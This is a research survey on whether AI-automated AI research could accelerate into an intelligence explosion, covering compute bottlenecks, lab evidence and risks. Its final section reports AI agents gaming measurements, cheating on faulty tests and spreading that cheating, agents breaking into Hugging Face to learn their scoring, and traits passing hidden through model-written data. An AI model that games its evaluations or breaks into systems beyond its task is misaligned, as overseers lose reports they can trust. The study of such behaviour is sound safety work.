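If efficiency doubled twice each time research inputs doubled in the past, r is 2. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research labor, which is enough for two more doublings of efficiency, and so on. If r is 0.5, the extra labor is enough for only half a doubling, and progress slows.

The threshold of 1 follows from the equation that Whitfill and Wu use for progress in algorithms. With A for algorithmic efficiency, it amounts to

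growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ − 1) × (research input)^λ

If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. When research inputs grow steadily, A ends up growing λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as they do, so this ratio is r. Now let AI do all the research on fixed chips, with labor as the only input that matters. The research input is then proportional to A, and

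growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ + λ − 1)

The exponent is positive exactly when r is above 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, r is 2, and if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. With φ = −1 and λ = 1, r is 0.5, and the three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

Limited compute makes the test harder to pass. In Greenblatt's model, doubling labor alone multiplies the research input by only 2^0.55, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With σ = 0.5, the research input can at most double, and the loop dies out unless each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own.

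Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to weak evidence and recommends running experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But it also cites scale-dependent improvements as a reason to think an explosion is less likely.

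### Does r count the chips twice?

Much of the measured progress in algorithms came from improvements that help more at larger scale, which could make estimates of r too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and four times as efficient in large ones. A company adopts it early, makes its training runs a thousand times larger, and then credits it with the full fourfold gain. On fixed hardware, the company couldn't have scaled up, and the gain would have stayed much smaller.

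Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure progress over short periods. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to calculate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

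To remove the effect of scale, the company would also train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and compare it with the 2025 curve. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson wants companies to publish such figures.

A correction of this size could still change the conclusion. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and his account of how companies measure progress is a guess, which strengthens the case for publishing real numbers. His calculation also covers only ideas a company has already found. With fixed compute, researchers might find fewer new ones, because they could never run trials at the larger sizes where some improvements first appear.

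### A long run takes a long time

More researchers can't make a training run finish sooner, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each generation. Progress could still be extremely fast. If there were four generations a year, each ten times as capable by some measure as the one before, capability by that measure would grow 10,000-fold in a year.

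Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names two main obstacles, fixed compute for experiments and months-long training runs, but suggests that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. If each generation of methods made training four times as efficient, a lab could halve the length of its next run and still get the equivalent of twice the compute. A first run of 90 days would be followed by runs of 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, and even an endless series would take 180 days in total.

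Real training runs would stop getting shorter long before that, because someone also has to test each model and deal with failures. Trials face the same limit on a smaller scale, since stopping them early can discard the candidate that would have performed best. A lab can keep fine-tuning its existing base model during a long run, so the wait delays new base models more than it delays better products.

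### Choosing what to test

When compute is scarce, choosing experiments well becomes more valuable, and a large supply of average ideas is worth little to a lab that can't test them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this further, arguing that it makes sense to run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best people. This is too strong, since agents can also fix bugs and analyze results.

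Ning and colleagues' agents kept about one change in 27. An agent with good enough judgement to raise this to one in nine would make three times as many discoveries with the same chips. Better judgement is therefore one of the main ways labor can replace compute. If AI judgement can improve far beyond the human level, historical estimates of σ may be too low, because they come from years when labs could hire more people but not much better ones.

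For now, judgement seems to be the agents' weak point. Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, runs Core Automation, a startup that aims to be the most automated AI lab in the world. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, an interview published in Chinese by 许, he says that agents carry out clear instructions very well but that their own ideas are usually poor. He thinks no model yet understands the field as deeply as a person who has spent ten years in it.

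*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of progress in AI. It can let the same chips do more AI work, or it can shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another in this model, so if people still have to choose the experiments, doing everything else faster helps less and less. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI to see how far labs trust their agents' judgement.

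### Data and engineering

Better data helped more than better model recipes in Patel and Han's small models, and agents can write new text as well as filter it. But writing 10 trillion tokens with a model like the largest in *K2-Horizon* would take about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. That is over a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the *K2-Horizon* model. Deciding how strictly to filter text also requires large trials.

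Some data are hard to generate no matter how much a company spends. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants discussed "last-mile" data, or records of how people do a particular real-world job. AI companies can easily collect such records from their own researchers, but not from most other workplaces. They might therefore automate AI research completely and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere.

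Engineering seems likely to limit automated research the least. One successful researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Both accounts date from July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

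Managing a frontier training run may take longer to automate than writing its code, because a lab does few such runs and a bad decision is expensive. People may therefore keep the final say for a while.

### Would cheap code produce a new architecture?

Tworek argues that architecture is now the bottleneck. He says the transformer has lasted so long mainly because alternatives were so expensive to try. The code for a new design was hard to write. Even if the design worked in a small model, somebody had to persuade the company to provide a lot of compute, and dozens of people might spend months scaling it up. Large companies had safer ways to spend the money.

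Now that agents make coding easier, Core Automation is returning to designs that others abandoned. It hopes to find an architecture that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Its human researchers still supply most of the ideas, and agents carry them out. Tworek, who founded the company and so has a stake in its approach, says that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would be a 30-fold speedup. He expects people to play an important part in AI research for at least two more years.

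Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents evidence that compute could limit this research. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small tests, and concluded that researchers couldn't have found the largest past advances by experimenting on small models and then scaling up, because developing and validating these advances took a lot of compute.

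A rough calculation suggests that cheaper code would cut the cost of small trials much more than that of large ones. If a researcher takes a month to write the code for a new architecture, that costs about $24,000 at $150 an hour. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 chip-hours, or $250 at $3 an hour. If the code became free, the total cost of a trial that size would fall to about a hundredth of what it was. One of Allen-Zhu's $100,000 runs would still cost $100,000 instead of $124,000, so the same budget would pay for only 24% more of them. Labs would have many more designs that look good in small models, and a longer queue for the large runs needed to find out which are worth using.

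Tworek's account of how OpenAI developed its reasoning models fits this picture. He says the team experimented with reinforcement learning for years without large gains. When it showed signs of working, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the team chips to scale it up, and the big improvement came only after that. An automated lab would have to decide whether to commit chips to each promising design, and it would have many more designs to choose from.

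### Explosion or plateau

The Georgetown workshop took place behind closed doors and brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues say that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently, so the report sets out four possibilities:

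- AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way as they appear. Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but each gain is too small to keep the process going, and progress levels off.
- Some tasks resist automation and set the pace for everything else. For example, if a fifth of the work still takes people as long as before, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.
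- As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, but people stay at the center of it.

In the first possibility, r is above its threshold, and in the second it is below. In the other two, the human share of the work matters more than r.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it is. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each group can explain away contrary results. For example, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could blame limited intelligence and the other the software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect a plateau can reply that these were the easy ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at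 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came too late for the workshop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. People who expect a plateau could still answer that the bottleneck hasn't slowed progress yet.

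## Is AI already speeding up base-model training at the leading labs?

AI is probably already speeding up base-model training at the leading labs, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. Google has documented a small saving in Gemini's training time, and OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Anthropic's models as a whole are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and outside evaluators who saw its internal data think AI caused most of the increase. No lab has published evidence that AI designed the architecture of a frontier base model.

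### One percent of Gemini's training time

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score better on an automatic test. One of its tasks was to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the routine cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. With AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes, the routine ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

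A routine that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its own time, so these figures imply that the routine had taken up roughly 5% of the training run. Even cutting its time to zero would have saved only that 5%. On a run of 69 million chip-hours, the size of the 10^26 FLOP example, a 1% saving is worth about $2 million at $3 an hour. But it is tiny as research progress, since Ho and colleagues' estimate of past gains in pretraining efficiency works out to about 2.5 times a year, and at that pace a 1% gain takes four days.

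This kind of improvement is much easier to check than a new optimizer or architecture, because a faster routine is supposed to compute the same result as the old one. Engineers can test it directly on full-size matrices instead of guessing from a small-scale trial whether the gain will hold.

### Claude's share of the work

A year later, AI was doing far more than tuning single routines. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

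If the tasks that Claude led used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff would get through all their work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speedup, such as a doubling, would have to come from Claude's help with tasks that people still lead. The estimate also covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to base models.

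### Thirteen models and OpenAI's own code

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from OpenAI, which published its record of pretraining loss on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques just harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki wants labs to use loss as a shared measure for safety limits, and judged this more important than the help the figures would give competitors.

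The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. Private code is useful for this because the models can't have memorized it from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the codebase "still the best thing" for the purpose. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each one into the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

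| Model or range | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there is little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls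 by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The exact factor depends on how one draws the lines, because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

### What else could bend the curve

Some of the bend may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The newer tokens tend to be longer, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and the line before 2026 would look too flat. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it wouldn't produce that year's fall unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the code sample is small. The philosopher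 Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

The kind of text seems a more serious problem. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more or better code will predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it improves at nothing else. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to make that change, since coding agents became one of the industry's main products. A second curve for ordinary prose would show how much of the improvement is general.

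Raschka would also like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, because the published chart plots them only by date. A lab can lower its loss by finding better methods or by training a larger model with the old ones, and a chart of loss over time doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Two years of research arriving at once

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public information can explain most of the bend without assuming that AI helped. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary human ideas together, and then used chips it couldn't exploit before.

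The later models also fit this timetable. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or two more scale-ups. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", without insisting that it happened, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

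A rough calculation shows that delayed scaling could be large enough. In the scaling law from the section on small and large models, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute. If all of the loss were reducible and α were 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a modern transformer, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven times as much compute:

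(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.093) ≈ 7

With α at 0.05, it would take about 37 times as much. Some of the loss is certainly irreducible, which raises both numbers, perhaps by a lot. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year, which is a ninefold increase over two years. Two years of postponed growth in compute, combined with two years of better methods and data, could plausibly explain the fall. Its size alone therefore isn't evidence that AI caused it.

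In response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but the shapes of the curves are informative.

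The data seem to show a sharp bend at OpenAI and a mild one at Anthropic, as expected if OpenAI was mostly catching up. If AI assistance were the main cause, the bends would probably be similar, since both companies had strong coding agents by early 2026. AI assistance, larger training runs or better data could explain Anthropic's milder acceleration.

Pachocki's forecast also fits the catching-up account. Overfeed.news quotes him as saying that OpenAI could "conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI thus expected AI's largest contributions to come after the fall it had just reported.

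### A better predictor isn't always a more capable model

Ability and pretraining loss can change independently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that Kaplan explains doesn't affect pretraining loss.

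In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but Techkoll reports that two indexes of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggest an explanation in a short research note published on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by working through a problem step by step before they answer. This skill raises their scores on the indexes because they can write at length during the tests. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly in this way while their loss barely changed, and the later ones mainly through better pretraining. In that case, the indexes could have risen steadily throughout.

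The three researchers offer this only as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026 without making its overall progress much faster. An index of model ability would then be a poor guide to the pace of base-model research, and the best evidence about Anthropic is based on such an index.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

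METR had staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

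Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. It included separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a model that didn't exist yet. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

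The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. After considering the redacted evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

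The index measures models after fine-tuning, so the public figure can't show how much of the speedup came from better base models. METR presumably learned much more about pretraining from the confidential data.

### How firm is 1.9?

The estimate depends a good deal on which models METR includes and where it lets the trend change. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

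The claim of a lasting acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

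Anthropic had made a similar estimate in its system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's testing. Moving the bend by a single model more than doubled the result:

| Analysis of Anthropic's index | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
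| Anthropic in April, bend at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April, bend at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |

All the estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but they don't establish how large it is. They also aren't independent, since they are based on largely the same scores.

Anthropic's public risk report in August also described a large speedup from AI, though one that less than doubled the pace, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The confidential version gave a central estimate just under a factor of two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold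 in July.

One reason for scepticism is the kind of task that the index measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on real research work inside the companies. The tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability were 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work. Research may still have sped up, because an agent that reliably finishes short tasks can save a researcher a lot of time.

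### How much of it did AI cause?

METR's estimate of AI's share is much more tentative than its estimate of the speedup. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this guess. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version. Outsiders can examine the curve but can't check most of METR's explanation for it.

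METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It also thought causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports that last point. The model's jump in scores was one of the first signs of faster progress, and Anthropic investigated whether AI had caused it. The company wrote in the system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible had told Anthropic in interviews that they made the advances without much help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic conceded that these accounts were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were secret. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored in line with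 the earlier trend.

So by Anthropic's own account, the best-documented jump in its capabilities came mostly from people. This doesn't contradict METR's 80%, which applies to the pace in autumn 2026, when researchers had been working with Mythos-class models for months. But it shows that human research alone can produce a sharp break in the curve, so a break in late 2025 or early 2026 is weak evidence of automation.

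### Did reinforcement learning arrive late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of short posts begun in 2024, offers another explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration. It may just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The pace at the frontier had roughly doubled once before, in the second half of 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and nobody credited coding agents for it because they were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no sign of speeding up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

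This is a strong objection to reading the curve as proof of automation, because it explains both the change and its size. The faster pace could also last under this explanation, as OpenAI's did after its break, so the continued rise in Anthropic's scores is consistent with both accounts.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that a late start on reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the acceleration. First, METR saw Anthropic's confidential figures on reinforcement learning and the compute devoted to it, and still credited most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check that judgement, but METR was well placed to notice a late start. Second, if Anthropic's pretraining loss really did fall faster in 2026, something else must have been improving too, because more reinforcement learning wouldn't have lowered that loss. However, METR calls that change less clear than OpenAI's, so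 late reinforcement learning may still explain a large part of the acceleration.

### Who bought the chips?

Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers faster but disputes how METR assigns the credit. Suppose AI makes the researchers K times as productive and the lab, with more ideas to test, raises their R&D compute by the same factor. In Greenblatt's model of labor and compute, progress becomes

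K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from AI and 45% from the added chips. If METR's 80% really covers both, AI's own share of the acceleration is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, and R&D compute accounts for 36%.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments have a separate compute budget. Staff interviews suggest that this distinction matters, because researchers now run many more experiments, which require compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another researcher said that ideas and compute, rather than code, now held the work back.

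The weakest step is the assumption that a lab can buy as much compute as it likes at a constant price. Anthropic has to obtain more chips or take them away from training and serving customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. The arithmetic is correct, and with costs rising that fast, a lab whose researchers became ten times as productive would only about double its R&D compute. An increase that steep isn't absurd during a chip shortage, though Tadepalli thinks a leading lab would have adjusted far more than that within a year.

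R&D compute was also growing quickly before the acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to You. Steady growth at that rate would be part of the old trend, so compute could explain the acceleration only if compute for experiments began growing faster than before or took a larger share of the total. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, but settling this question would require data covering several years.

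The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the extra progress. But Tadepalli's lower share is the better figure for predicting what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because the extra compute would not be available.

### What the speedup implies about bottlenecks

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. Taken at face value, the published figures still narrow down the views about bottlenecks from the previous section.

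If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Greenblatt attributes a third of progress to larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. Algorithms must then be improving about 2.1 times as fast because of AI:

(1.72 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 2.1

This rules out the view that compute alone drives progress in algorithms, since AI labor would then have had no effect. It also narrowly rules out the model with σ = 0.5, in which labor alone can at most double the pace. Milder bottlenecks, which would cap the pace at five or six times the old one, are still possible.

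Even the narrow result may not hold. At the lower end of METR's interval, a pace of 1.5, the same calculation gives 1.6, which is below the ceiling. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster than before, the ceiling was higher, and the figures are even weaker evidence of what labor can do alone. People who expect compute to stop an explosion can therefore accept nearly everything METR has published.

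Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better methods are only one part of progress, so doubling the pace means finding them two to three times as fast. Experiments need compute as well as labor, and if both matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up that pace takes more labor every month. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup from internal models at about 12 times.

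There are reasons to doubt that agreement. In an informal poll in April, 130 Anthropic employees estimated that Mythos Preview gave them a speedup of about four times on average. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such a question are unreliable, partly because people now do different work. It also calculated then that doubling overall progress would take a speedup of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. By that standard, a speedup of 12 times is far too small to double progress, but by Cotra's it is more than enough. So if progress has doubled, either Anthropic's calculation overstated the speedup needed or something besides AI contributed.

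### No AI-designed architecture in the public record

None of this evidence shows what changed inside the models. A lower pretraining loss can come from a larger run, better data, a better optimizer or a new architecture, and OpenAI published only the combined result. METR's index also includes gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic's 26% measures who led the work, not which of the resulting ideas went into a base model. AlphaEvolve's contribution is specific enough to classify. It changed how the chips carried out a calculation, but not the network's design.

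The labs' silence isn't strong evidence that AI has designed nothing, because labs treat their best training methods as trade secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show. A lab could already be using an architecture that an agent invented in 2026 without anyone outside the company knowing. But the agents that outsiders have observed mostly tuned and recombined known methods, and Anthropic credited people with the advances behind Mythos Preview.

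A lab could answer the question without revealing its methods. It could train two base models with the same compute and data, one with the changes its agents proposed and one without, and publish both losses. Repeating this at several model sizes would also show whether the agents' changes help more or less as models grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published loss curves they used to keep secret, so they could conceivably publish this comparison too.

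## What risks does automated base-model development bring, and what is proposed against them?

A flaw in a base model spreads further than a flaw in fine-tuning, because every assistant and specialist model that a lab builds on the base model can inherit it. The best-documented risk is that agents game the measurements a lab uses to decide which training methods to keep. Model-written data could also pass on hidden traits, new architectures could make a model's reasoning unreadable, and models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Training that needs less compute also weakens laws that use compute to decide which models need oversight. Most of the proposed remedies are meant to slow progress or let outsiders check it, and they do little about hidden traits.

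### False gains that spread

An agent can lower a model's loss without making the model better. It might let test text get into the training data, or write an architecture that accidentally lets the model see each token before predicting it. ASI-ARCH discarded designs with suspiciously low losses for this reason, and agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on test questions despite a rule against it. In a loop that keeps improving one training recipe, the change that produced a false gain becomes part of the code that every later trial starts from.

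Even rare cheating matters, because few honest changes help. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 45 changes from 1,197 trials. If the agents had also cheated undetected in another 1% of the trials, they would have kept about 12 false improvements, roughly a fifth of the new total.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly.

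Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

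When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is a bit strong, since accepted cheats spread much more, but a third of the agents is still a lot.

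Shared records also make research agents productive, as Ning and colleagues found when they removed the log of past trials. Such a log consists mostly of honest failures, which may also encourage cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

There is counter-evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most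 experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model. Prime Intellect's monitor found no cheating in 153 long research runs conducted after the company tightened its rules.

Agents have also targeted a scoring system outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

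Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to warn the others before it is accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record had already accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

For base models, hidden tests would mean measuring loss on text the agents can't see and repeating the winning trials at a larger size. Leaked test text gives no advantage on fresh text, so engineers should catch false gains from leaks before a frontier run, which would cost about $200 million at $3 per chip-hour. Changes that really lower the loss but cause harm nobody measures are harder to catch.

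### Traits that pass through data

An automated lab would probably use its own models to write much of its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such data can carry traits that no reader could find in it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on only those numbers, and it named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

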